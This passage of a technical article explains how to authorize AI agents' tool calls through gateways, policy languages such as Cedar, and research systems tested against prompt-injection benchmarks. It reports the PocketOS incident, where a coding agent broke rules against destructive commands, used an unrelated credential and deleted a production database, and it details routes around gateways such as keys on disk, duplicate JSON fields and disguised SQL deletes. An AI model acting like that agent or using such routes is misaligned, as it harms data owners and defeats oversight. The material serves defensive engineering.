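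The last condition, usually called failing closed, is inconvenient because customers have to wait if the policy service is down and the gateway refuses every call. Somebody will then propose letting calls through until the service recovers. Baran cites guidance from the industry group CoSAI that requires gateways for highly capable agents to fail closed and to have a planned fallback, such as handing the work to a person. The condition also applies to partial failures. The gateway in Baran's first arrangement reads only a limited portion of each request, so an argument in a long request could fall outside the part that the policy examines. If the gateway cannot find the refund amount, for example, it should refuse the refund.

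Four routes break these conditions particularly often:

| Route | How a call avoids the gateway | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Shell with network access | The agent writes its own web request to the service | Restrict outbound connections and withhold credentials |
| Key on disk | The agent finds a credential that a person or script left in a file | Move keys into a separate store and revoke the old ones |
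| Locally run tool server | The server runs on the agent's machine and contacts the service with its own credential | Run it behind the gateway, on another machine |
| Older interface | The service still accepts requests at an endpoint without the newer protections | Apply the protections in the service itself |

Local tool servers deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Huang and colleagues automatically analyzed 6,137 MCP servers and found insecure authorization in 2,846 (46.4%). Some of these servers did not check authorization at all. Others obtained authorization once and reused it for every later call, whoever made it. Another program on the same machine could use such a server's access by sending it a call, without stealing any credential.

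### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known accident of this kind involved both keys on disk and an older interface. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 (some reports say 25 April), a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted on Railway, a cloud service.

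The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

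The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, calling `volumeDelete` with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. The request was authenticated and the token had access to everything in the account, so Railway deleted the volume, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

Cursor's instructions and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the written rules clearly did not prevent the call.

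Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's response in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the request and explained why it had been so destructive. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. The API had no such delay. Abdelwahab called the endpoint a legacy one and wrote that the agent had bypassed protections that existed elsewhere in the product.

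The backups seemed to have gone as well. Crane wrote, quoting Railway's documentation, that the company kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy he could restore, he said, was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later said that deleting the volume this way also made its backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The company also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

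More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* quotes Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and reports that it was apparently complete. Railway then changed the API so that deletions through it also wait 48 hours, and delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change to volume deletions on 1 May and gave this incident as the reason.

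Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning each has an administrator's full power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, or for a single project and environment. He conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the broadest access.

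Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a project token works only in one environment. A project token for staging could not have deleted a production volume, so Crane was wrong about environments. But these tokens differ in how many resources they reach, and none restricts its holder to managing domains. In a later Railway forum post, *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, 0xsikipon complained that a project token could create and delete volumes but not rename them. If Crane needed the token for production domains, even the narrowest one would have let the agent delete the production database.

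Read-only access was awkward to arrange too. The user mariocodesforfun asked about it on the forum and was told that tokens inherit their user's access, so getting it meant inviting another user with a weaker role. Railway's OAuth system offers finer permissions for outside applications. The company's current guidance lists separate viewer, member and admin levels for workspaces and projects.

The agent never called a gateway, so a perfect gateway policy would have made no difference. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own MCP server, which has predefined tools and short-lived tokens. An agent with a shell and a key on disk can ignore that server, as this one could have, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue there is too strong. Moving the key off the computer would have closed that route, and Crane accepts this part of the blame in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*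 (2026): "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

Of Railway's changes, the 48-hour delay is the most useful against an agent like this one, because it protects the volume whichever client sends the request. It gives the owner two days to notice the deletion, though it does not check whether anyone authorized it.

### What an agent acting for a person may do

Several parties have a say in what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and the safe rule is that all of them must agree. The agent's effective authority is then the intersection of five sets of requests:

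E = O ∩ A ∩ P ∩ C ∩ D

O is the set of requests that the owner of the data or system permits agents to make, A is the set that the policy for this particular agent permits, P is the set that the person could make, C is the set that the credential allows, and D is the set that the destination system's own rules accept. Each request is complete, with its operation, resource and arguments. A request must fail if it is missing from any of these sets.

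Suppose a support clerk assigns ticket 4182 to the agent, and the customer's whole payment for order 9127 was £60. The limits on refunds might be as follows:

| Source of the limit | Refunds it would permit by itself |
|---|---|
| Owner policy (O) | Up to £200 on any order with an open ticket |
| Agent policy (A) | Up to £60 on order 9127 |
| The clerk's rights (P) | Up to £100 on any order |
| The access token (C) | Refunds on order 9127, with no amount stated |
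| The payment system's rules (D) | Up to the amount paid and not yet refunded, to the card that paid |

For amounts, the intersection is the lowest limit, which here is £60. If a colleague has already refunded £20, the payment system's limit drops to £40. A request for £50 would then pass the gateway and fail in the payment system. If the clerk is a trainee who may refund only £25, the agent is also limited to £25, and somebody more senior has to approve the rest.

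No single component has to compute the whole intersection. The gateway can apply the owner policy, the agent policy and the clerk's rights, while the payment system validates the token and applies its own rules. This works as long as each can refuse a request that the other accepts, and neither skips its own check because the other approved the request.

The shop has to choose the right person's rights for P. If it used the customer's, the intersection would contain no refunds. Some agents don't act for a particular person, so P drops out of the intersection and the other four sets have to be narrow enough without it.

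P can also be left out by accident. Railway lets administrators restrict which projects each person can reach, but those restrictions do not apply to a workspace token, because it authenticates as the workspace and not as a person. Railway therefore tells customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access. In the PocketOS case every set was too large: no policy applied to the agent's request, the person was the founder, the token covered his whole account, and the API accepted immediate deletion.

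Different people usually write the owner policy and the agent policy. At the shop, the finance team is responsible for payments, while the support team builds the agent. Millstone and colleagues propose a two-tier rule for this situation. The data owner sets the maximum permissions, and the agent's policy can only restrict them further. If the support team wrote a policy allowing £500 refunds, the finance team's £200 limit would still apply.

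The rule works because the two tiers have different powers. Every call starts as denied, and only a matching rule in the owner policy can make it eligible. After that, either policy can leave the call permitted, hold it for an outside decision or deny it, and the most restrictive answer applies. Limits combine in the same direction, so the lower of two caps applies, and a field stays available only if both policies allow it. From this Millstone and colleagues prove that

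allowed(owner policy + agent policy) ⊆ allowed(owner policy).

Adding a restriction can shrink the set of permitted calls but never enlarge it, and the order of the rules does not matter. The credential sets a separate outer limit, because the gateway's approval of a call cannot expand what the token's grant allows.

The proof does not show that the ceiling is sensible. If the finance team types £2,000 instead of £200, the gateway will enforce £2,000. The guarantee also does not cover the finance team deliberately raising the ceiling by adding another permission. Millstone and colleagues let an agent with no policy of its own operate up to the owner's ceiling, so the support agent would get the full £200 if somebody forgot to register its policy. A cautious organisation would make the gateway refuse any agent without a policy.

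### Snap's gateway

Snap runs this kind of system, with a gateway in front of more than 60 MCP servers that offer over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Casper, an agent that works on their behalf, made about 1.6 million tool calls through the gateway. Automated programs make several million more each week.

When an agent calls a restricted tool for an employee, the gateway checks that both the agent and the employee are allowed to use it. If Casper has permission to use a team's tool but the employee who asked is not on that team, the gateway refuses the call. It also refuses if the employee has permission but Casper does not, so an employee with wide access cannot pass all of it on to Casper.

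Each agent at Snap has its own registered identity and starts with read-only permissions. It can receive a destructive tool only if both its team and the tool's owner approve. This resembles the ceiling that Millstone and colleagues propose, except that Snap gets the owner's agreement one tool at a time.

To carry both identities, Snap built a signed Agent Attestation Token that names the original requester and the agent. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names somebody else as the requester, and they must verify that person first. For example, when an employee asks for something in Slack, the service verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it gets a token. The model cannot change the requester's name through anything it writes.

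Snap also passes the information to the systems behind the gateway. Its internal services receive the attestation token with the call, which solves the problem Snap had in its early test. For outside services such as Jira, a separate system adds the employee's credential, so Jira can apply the permissions it already has for that employee.

However, most of the gateway's traffic comes from programs that aren't acting for an employee, so P is missing from the intersection for those calls. Their safety depends more on how narrowly Snap has written each program's permissions.

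### The case for and against a central gateway

Consistency is the best argument for a central gateway. Huang and colleagues found that 46.4% of the servers they studied handled authorization insecurely, so leaving each team to write its own checks is risky. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the default paths in popular programming frameworks (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit) also leave the authorization decision to whoever builds the application. In the paper's demonstration, an unguarded framework made an unauthorized payout in a simulated payment system, while a check in front of the tool blocked the same call.

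A gateway also spares teams repeated work. Baran points out that a company can replace one agent framework with another and keep the same rules. Snap reports that a team created a new tool server and had it on the gateway within a week, and that Casper got access to it at the same time. The access decision itself took at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's tests.

The objection to checking at the gateway is that everything then depends on one component. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes a flaw in an open-source MCP gateway from the Kuadrant project that let some requests skip the session check and choose the server to which the gateway forwarded them. Such a flaw in a gateway may expose every service behind it. Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats his design. He also notes that tampered copies of LiteLLM, a widely used proxy for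 AI traffic, were available for about three hours and were downloaded roughly 47,000 times. A gateway should also fail closed, which means its outage stops every agent in the company.

Credentials raise a similar worry, because a gateway that attaches keys to calls needs access to many keys. An attack on the hosting service Railway in October 2026 shows how much an intruder can get from a central store of secrets. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the intruder moved between several of the company's systems and decrypted customers' variables, the settings in which applications commonly keep passwords and keys. The theft affected up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway is not an agent gateway, but a gateway's store of keys would be just as attractive to an intruder.

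Spreading credentials across many places is no safer, as PocketOS found. Snap's compromise is to keep credentials for outside services in an older token service that its security team owns, separate from both the gateway and the tool servers. The credentials are still in one place, but the gateway's code, which handles text from agents, doesn't guard them.

A central gateway may also lack the knowledge to judge a call. Baran gives the example of a renamed field. If the shop's programmers change `amount_gbp` to `amount`, a gateway rule that looks for the old name will find nothing. The gateway should then refuse every refund until someone updates the rule, because an outage is better than unlimited refunds. A gateway can also misinterpret responses. Railway's API returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, even when it denies a request for lack of authorization. A gateway that recorded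 only the status would log the refusal as a success.

The people who know a tool can write its rules, even if central software enforces them. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes tool servers in which engineers declare each tool's risk alongside its code. For example, adding a comment counts as a contained change, while merging code or deleting records in bulk counts as critical. Cloudflare plans to let server owners set the same controls through a central portal.

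Checks in every service avoid many of these problems, and they apply to requests that arrive by any route. But a company can write such checks only for systems it controls. PocketOS could not add a limit on deletion to Railway's API, and a shop that uses an outside payment provider may not be able to make that provider's system recognise ticket 4182. The gateway may be the only place where the shop can enforce the £60 limit.

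According to Baran, CoSAI's guidance is to check authorization at each step and again at the final system. That seems right, provided the two checks are not identical. The gateway should apply the limits that depend on the task, such as allowing a refund only for a particular order and only up to the parcel's value. The payment system should apply the rules that must hold for every caller, such as never refunding more than the customer paid and sending the money only to the original card. If the shop controls both systems, the gateway can pass on the ticket's ID in a form the agent cannot forge, so the payment system can apply the £60 limit too.

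Suppose the agent then finds the payment system's key in an old script and bypasses the gateway. It still cannot send money to a stranger's card. But with an ordinary key and no ticket attached, it could fully refund every customer whose parcel arrived safely, unless the payment system also refuses refund requests that do not come through an approved route.

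## Limiting operations and the resources they act on

The limits on ticket 4182 apply to effects, such as money leaving the shop or somebody reading a customer's order. A gateway receives only a tool name and some arguments, so it has to infer the call's effect from these. If it infers the wrong effect, it applies a correct rule to an operation that the rule wasn't meant for.

### What counts as an operation

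An operation is what a call changes or reveals in the destination system. Neither the HTTP method nor the tool's name reliably identifies it.

An HTTP request's method does not reliably show whether the request reads or changes something, so a gateway cannot depend on making an agent read-only by allowing only GET. By convention, GET reads something and DELETE deletes it, but GraphQL, a query language for web services, usually sends changes as POST requests to a single address and puts the operation in the body. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was sent this way. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to send every message as a POST, so reading ticket 4182 and refunding its order use the same method. A GET request can also make changes, because a programmer can build a link that cancels a subscription when somebody opens it.

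Tool names can mislead in the same way. A database tool called `query` sounds harmless, but if it passes its text straight to a PostgreSQL database, the agent could send this:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 9127 RETURNING *
)
SELECT * FROM gone;
```

The statement ends with a SELECT and returns rows like any other query. It also deletes the order.

One call can have several effects, and the agent needs permission for all of them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which the application declares the effects of each tool. An email to two recipients counts as two sends, and the monitor refuses the call unless the policy covers both. The declarations have to be complete. When the researchers registered a batch tool without declaring all its effects, the monitor let through an undeclared deletion. If the shop's `refund_order` tool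 also closes the ticket, its declaration should list both effects.

### Translating a call into an authorization request

Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, evaluates requests with four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context. The gateway could translate the £60 refund like this:

| Part | Value | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `Agent::"ticket-4182"` | The identity that arrives outside the arguments |
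| Action | `Action::"refund"` | The gateway's own entry for `refund_order` |
| Resource | `Payment::"9127"` | The shop's payment record for the order number in the call |
| Context | `amount_pence: 6000` | The amount in the call, multiplied by 100 |

The amount is in pence because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers. Converting pounds to pence is part of the security check, because if a programmer forgot to multiply by 100, a limit of 6000 would allow refunds of up to £6,000 instead of £60.

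Somebody has to write a translation like this for every tool. AC4A, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, maps each operation in an application to the permissions it requires. They point out that such systems depend on an accurate model of the application, and applications change. Suppose the payments team adds an optional argument, `include_delivery_fee`, to the refund tool. A gateway that ignored unfamiliar arguments would check the £60 and forward the whole call, so the customer would also get the delivery fee.

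The safe rule is to refuse any call that the translation does not fully cover. Agenra's monitor rejects undeclared arguments as well as missing or malformed resources.

### A policy for ticket 4182

This Cedar policy covers reading and refunds. A rule for the reply would have the same form.

```
// Rule 1: read the ticket and the records filed under it
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ticket-4182",
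  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Ticket::"4182"
);

// Rule 2: refund this payment, up to £60
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ticket-4182",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Payment::"9127"
)
when { context.amount_pence > 0 && context.amount_pence <= 6000 };

// Rule 3: no refund while the bank is reversing the payment
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
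)
when { resource.chargeback_open };
```

Rule 3 deals with chargebacks, in which a customer asks their bank to reverse a card payment. If the shop also issued a refund, the customer would get the money twice. The shop's payment records supply the value of `chargeback_open`.

The policy has no line for default deny because Cedar always applies it. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule matches. A rule matches when its principal, action and resource fit the request and its condition is true. Rule 1 covers only reading, so it matches none of these three refund requests:

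| Request | Rule 2 (permit) | Rule 3 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund £60 | Matches: the agent, action and payment fit, and 6,000 is within the limit | Does not match: no chargeback is open | Allow |
| Refund £600 | Does not match: 60,000 is over the limit | Does not match | Deny, because no permit rule matches |
| Refund £60 after the customer has started a chargeback | Matches | Matches | Deny, because a forbid rule matches |

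Rule 2 limits each refund, not their total. A limit on the total needs a record of earlier calls.

Forbid rules override permit rules because many people may add permit rules over the years. The finance team can tell that rule 3 will hold just by reading it. If a permit rule could override it, they would have to read every permit rule in the shop, including any that colleagues added later. The order of the rules doesn't matter either. In a list where the first matching rule wins, as in many firewalls, moving a line can reverse a decision. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for agents that avoids this by always evaluating forbid rules before allow rules.

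Forbid rules do have a weakness. If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. Suppose an old payment record has no `chargeback_open` field. Rule 3 then causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and rule 2 allows the refund. An error in a permit rule is safer, since ignoring the rule leaves the request denied. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found the same asymmetry in their own rule format, so for confirmations and authorizations their compiler prefers rules that require a fact over rules that forbid its opposite. The shop could do likewise by adding this condition to rule 2:

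```
resource has chargeback_open && !resource.chargeback_open
```

Cedar can also validate a policy against a schema before anyone deploys it. That would catch the missing field if the schema describes the records accurately.

### Permission for an operation and for an object

An operation-level check decides whether the agent may issue refunds at all, and an object-level check decides which payment it may refund. Rule 2 contains both. If it had only `resource` in place of `resource == Payment::"9127"`, the agent could refund up to £60 on any payment in the shop. This mistake is easy to miss because a test that refunds the right payment would still pass.

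Rule 1 uses the shop's records for the object-level check. Cedar's `in` is true for ticket 4182 itself and for anything the shop has filed under it, such as order 9127. If the agent asks to read order 5530, which belongs to someone else, no rule matches and Cedar denies the request. The rule's author didn't need to know the order number, but whoever maintains the links between tickets and orders has some control over access. An agent that could file order 5530 under ticket 4182 could then read it.

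Tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with attacks hidden in the data, show how much object-level checks matter. One of the benchmark's built-in defences, a tool filter, has a model choose which tools the task needs and removes the rest. Yu and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 79.2% to 58.3%. Shi and colleagues also found that the filter prevented some useful work, which they attribute to its ignoring the arguments passed to tools. It can either remove the payment tool, which prevents legitimate payments, or leave it, which allows payments to anyone.

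### Shell, SQL and arbitrary web requests

General-purpose tools such as `run_shell` and `execute_sql` are hard to limit because their argument is a program. The gateway can tell almost nothing about a call's effect from the tool's name, so it would have to find the operation and the resource inside a string that the model wrote.

The 2026 MCP specification lets a server mark some arguments for copying into HTTP headers, where a gateway can read them easily. In MCP's example, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, an `execute_sql` tool copies the database region into a header, which lets a gateway route or limit calls by region. The SQL stays in the body, so the header shows that a statement is going to `us-west1`, but not whether it reads one order or deletes all of them.

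One approach is to parse the command and allow it only if it appears safe. This is most practical for SQL, which has a well-defined grammar. A proper parser would find the DELETE in the earlier example. It would have more trouble with `SELECT archive_order(9127)`, because its effect depends on code stored in the database.

Shell commands are much harder to limit. An agent that can't use `rm` can still delete files with `find . -delete`, a line of Python or a script it wrote itself. A list of permitted commands is better than a list of forbidden ones, but it may include ordinary programs such as `find` and `tar`, which can run other programs. Arbitrary web requests are similarly hard to limit because their effect depends on the server that receives them. The gateway can read a request's method, address and body, but it can translate them into an operation and a resource only for services that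 somebody has described.

Another approach is to replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as `get_order` and `refund_order`. A programmer writes the SQL in advance, and the model supplies only an order number and an amount. Each call then maps easily to an action and a resource. But somebody has to predict what the agent will need. That's easy for ticket 4182, but an agent investigating why parcels keep disappearing in Leeds would soon need a query that nobody had written.

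The last approach lets the agent write any SQL it likes but connects it to the database through a restricted account:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, orders TO support_reader;
```

The database now refuses the hidden DELETE however the agent phrases it. This is more reliable than parsing because the component that executes the statement also checks it, so there is no second interpretation to disagree with. But a read-only role has some gaps of its own:

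- PostgreSQL functions can run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and by default any role may call a new function. If `archive_order` works this way, the read-only role can still archive orders through it. Hardy's compiler had the same flaw.
- PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes transactions read-only by default. It is no substitute for withholding permissions, because the agent can switch it off with one statement.
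- The role can read every customer's orders. Row-level security, a feature that filters which rows each role can access, can limit it to order 9127. But if the filter takes the ticket number from a session setting, an agent that writes its own SQL can change the number.

Narrow tools are the best choice for ticket 4182. The agent investigating lost parcels needs a restricted account, preferably on a copy of the data without names and addresses. Parsing is useful alongside either because it catches mistakes early and gives the agent a helpful error message, but it is too easy to evade to be the only control. A shell needs the equivalent of a restricted account, which is a confined environment with no credentials and only the files and network access the job requires.

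### When the checker and the executor disagree

A gateway and a destination system both interpret the same request, and any difference between their interpretations can become a way around the policy.

A name may refer to one object during the check and to another during execution. Suppose the refund tool accepts "latest" as an order number. The gateway looks it up, finds order 9127 and approves the refund. If the customer places another order before the payment system does its own lookup, the refund goes to the wrong order. The gateway could prevent this by replacing "latest" with 9127 before forwarding the call. File paths have the same problem, since a path can pass through a link that somebody redirects after the check. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual object before deciding, then confirms that the operation reaches that object when it runs.

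JSON, the text format of MCP messages, allows a subtler disagreement. Its standard recommends that each name in an object appear only once but does not require it, and programs differ in what they do with repeats:

```json
{"order_id": "9127", "amount_gbp": 60, "amount_gbp": 600}
```

If a request gives the amount twice, first as £60 and then as £600, a gateway that keeps the first value approves £60, while a payment system that keeps the last sends the customer £600. The gateway should reject requests with repeated field names. It should also build a new request from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original text, which removes other ambiguities that nobody has thought of yet.

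The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which repeat information from the request body, create a third opportunity. The 2026 specification requires a server that processes the body to reject a request if either header is missing or doesn't match the body, returning HTTP status 400 and error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`).

A gateway that reads only the headers relies on the server to check that they match the body. MCP requires servers to do this, but servers built for older versions don't have to. An agent could declare an older version of the protocol, then put `read_order` in the header and `refund_order` in the body. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends, but does not require, that gateways enforcing policy on these headers check the declared version and reject requests that are too old or don't declare one.

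The encoding rules could also let a client get around a gateway's block on a tool. Names with unusual characters are sent in Base64, which the server decodes before comparing them with the body. A misbehaving client could encode an ordinary name such as `refund_order`, and the server would decode it, find that it matches and accept it. A gateway that only blocked the literal name would let the call through, but one that used default deny would refuse it, because the encoded text is not on the list of permitted tools.

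As the tool stands, the gateway could not check the £60 limit from headers anyway. A server may copy text, true-or-false values and integers into headers, but not arguments with the general type `number`, which `amount_gbp` would need for amounts such as £59.50. The shop could switch to whole pence, but it's simpler for the gateway to read the body.

### Generating a policy for each task

Rule 2 specifies one agent, one payment and one amount, so each ticket needs its own version. The shop can create these by filling in a template from its records. For agents with more varied work, researchers have tried having a language model write the policy.

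For each task, a model in Progent reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Any call the rules don't cover is forbidden. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refuses. If a refund limit drops from £60 to £40, no such call exists, and the update takes effect automatically. If the limit rises from £60 to £600, the new policy allows a £61 refund that the old one refuses, so the update needs approval.

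Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the results are not evidence for the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and the expansions, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take little work.

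What Shi and colleagues prove is that the set of calls the agent may make cannot grow without approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, every automatic update from P to P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

This does not show whether the initial policy was right, or whether the person approving an expansion made a good decision. Progent also assumes that the user who makes the request is honest. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the shop's requests come from customers, and a customer may be the attacker. The shop would have to generate the policy from its own records, without using the complaint.

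Progent also lets an organization put a fixed policy above the generated ones. Shi and colleagues write that the combination can allow only what the fixed policy allows, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. If no fixed rule matches a call, the algorithm passes the call to the generated policy, which may allow it. Suppose the finance team's fixed rule allows refunds up to £200. A £500 refund doesn't match that rule, so a generated rule could permit it. To prevent this, the team would have to explicitly forbid refunds above £200.

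Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Although they were comparing Progent with their own system, their explanation for the remaining attacks is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so a policy derived from the request could not restrict the payee.

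### Compiling a written policy

NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' own system, instead starts from the organization's written policy and translates it into rules once. A model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, and ordinary code then checks whether each rule could work with the available tools. The rules that pass run without a model and use only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, not the agent's claims.

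Many of the proposed rules were unusable. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidates from an airline's policy and 13% of the 53 from a retailer's. The retailer's policy required agents to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

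The researchers tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at companies with written policies. To keep the scoring independent, they counted violations using a separate handwritten set of rules instead of the rules being tested. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. If one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes, the starting figures drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the improvement is still large. Task success on single attempts rose from 39% to 48% for the airline and fell from 52% to 50% for the retailer, and neither change was statistically significant. The airline improvement was significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times in a row.

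On AgentDojo, the cost in useful work varied enormously:

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed with no attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The agent performs very poorly on the Slack tasks because the main rules block any action on a channel, person or link that the user didn't name. Many of these tasks require the agent to find those things in messages, which is also how it finds an attacker's link. The shop can avoid most of this problem because its agent doesn't choose where a refund goes. The payment record already identifies the card.

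The zero for banking doesn't count 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent made a payment that the attacker had ordered, but sent it to somebody the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't treat these as successful attacks because the attacker's goal was not met, and the policy permitted them because the payee was familiar. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, with some knowledge of the attacks.

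They offer no formal proof, and they note that two rules can each pass the checks and still block each other when combined. They publish every rule they enforced but not the compiler, so others can inspect the translations but can't repeat them.

### Proofs about policy changes

Changing a policy can also have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. The monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. A task that deletes A and then B used to work but now fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which it couldn't do before.

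Agenra checks such changes with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that if a change passes their checks, every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed will still work under the new one, provided the tools return the same results. They tested the checks on 51 changes they had written. The checks approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something.

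A change to an agent's limits can preserve existing work and still be unsafe. In one application, an agent may email a report once. Raising that limit to two passed the check that everything that used to work still worked, but it also allowed a second email.

The part of Agenra that checks live calls also runs in Lean, so the proofs apply to the code in use. They don't cover the Python code that translates tool calls before the check, where a forgotten multiplication can turn £60 into £6,000. They also depend on the application declaring each tool's effects correctly and on calls running one at a time.

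In tests with live agents, an unprotected agent running the open model Qwen sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one running Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, as did a simpler, hand-written guard. The Qwen agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and the Hermes agent only 10, with or without a guard, so the attacks caused the lost work, not the checks. Newer Claude models resisted every attack in the GitHub tests without protection, so those tests could not show any benefit from it.

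### A correct monitor with a wrong rule

A monitor that works perfectly will still enforce a mistaken rule. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues gave it a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants to send them.

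They caught it by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. This test is easy and sensible, but it mainly finds rules that are too strict. One of their travel rules was too lenient. The written policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, the rule let an attacker's event into the calendar. Replaying conversations that contain no attack is unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake.

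Shivakumar and colleagues made a similar omission in their own policy for emailing the report. It required that the text be public and go to the right person, but not that it come from the step that removes confidential fields. Five of the calls they recorded from live agents would have sent text from another source, and the policy allowed all five. They later added the missing rule. They also systematically introduced errors into 67 policies, seven of which then failed to load. Of the rest, 31 gave the same results as before, 22 blocked useful work, five allowed something forbidden and two did both.

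The finance team can best judge whether rule 2 is right, even if nobody on it can read Cedar. Before anyone writes the policy, the team can list sample requests and the decisions it expects: allow £60 on order 9127, refuse £60.01, refuse any refund on order 5530, and refuse £60 during a chargeback. The gateway's owners can run that list after every change and replay last month's tickets to find rules that are too strict. The list should contain more refusals than approvals, because customers will complain about a refund they didn't get but not about one they shouldn't have had.

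## Limiting the fields an agent can send and receive

Rule 1 in the policy for ticket 4182 lets the agent read order 9127. The agent needs the item, its price and the delivery status, but the rule also lets it read the rest of the record, which may include the customer's card number, home address and notes from the fraud team. Permission to update a whole record is also too broad. An agent that may update ticket 4182 in order to close it could also change the customer's email address on the ticket, which the shop uses to check where replies go.

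### An old flaw in web services

Long before agents existed, web developers were failing to limit which fields a caller could read or change. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security flaws, calls this broken object property level authorization. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* explains that OWASP created the category in 2023 by merging two older ones. In excessive data exposure, a service returns fields that the caller shouldn't receive. In mass assignment, it accepts changes to fields that the caller shouldn't control. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* gives the example of a user who gets a better subscription by adding `account-type=business` to a request.

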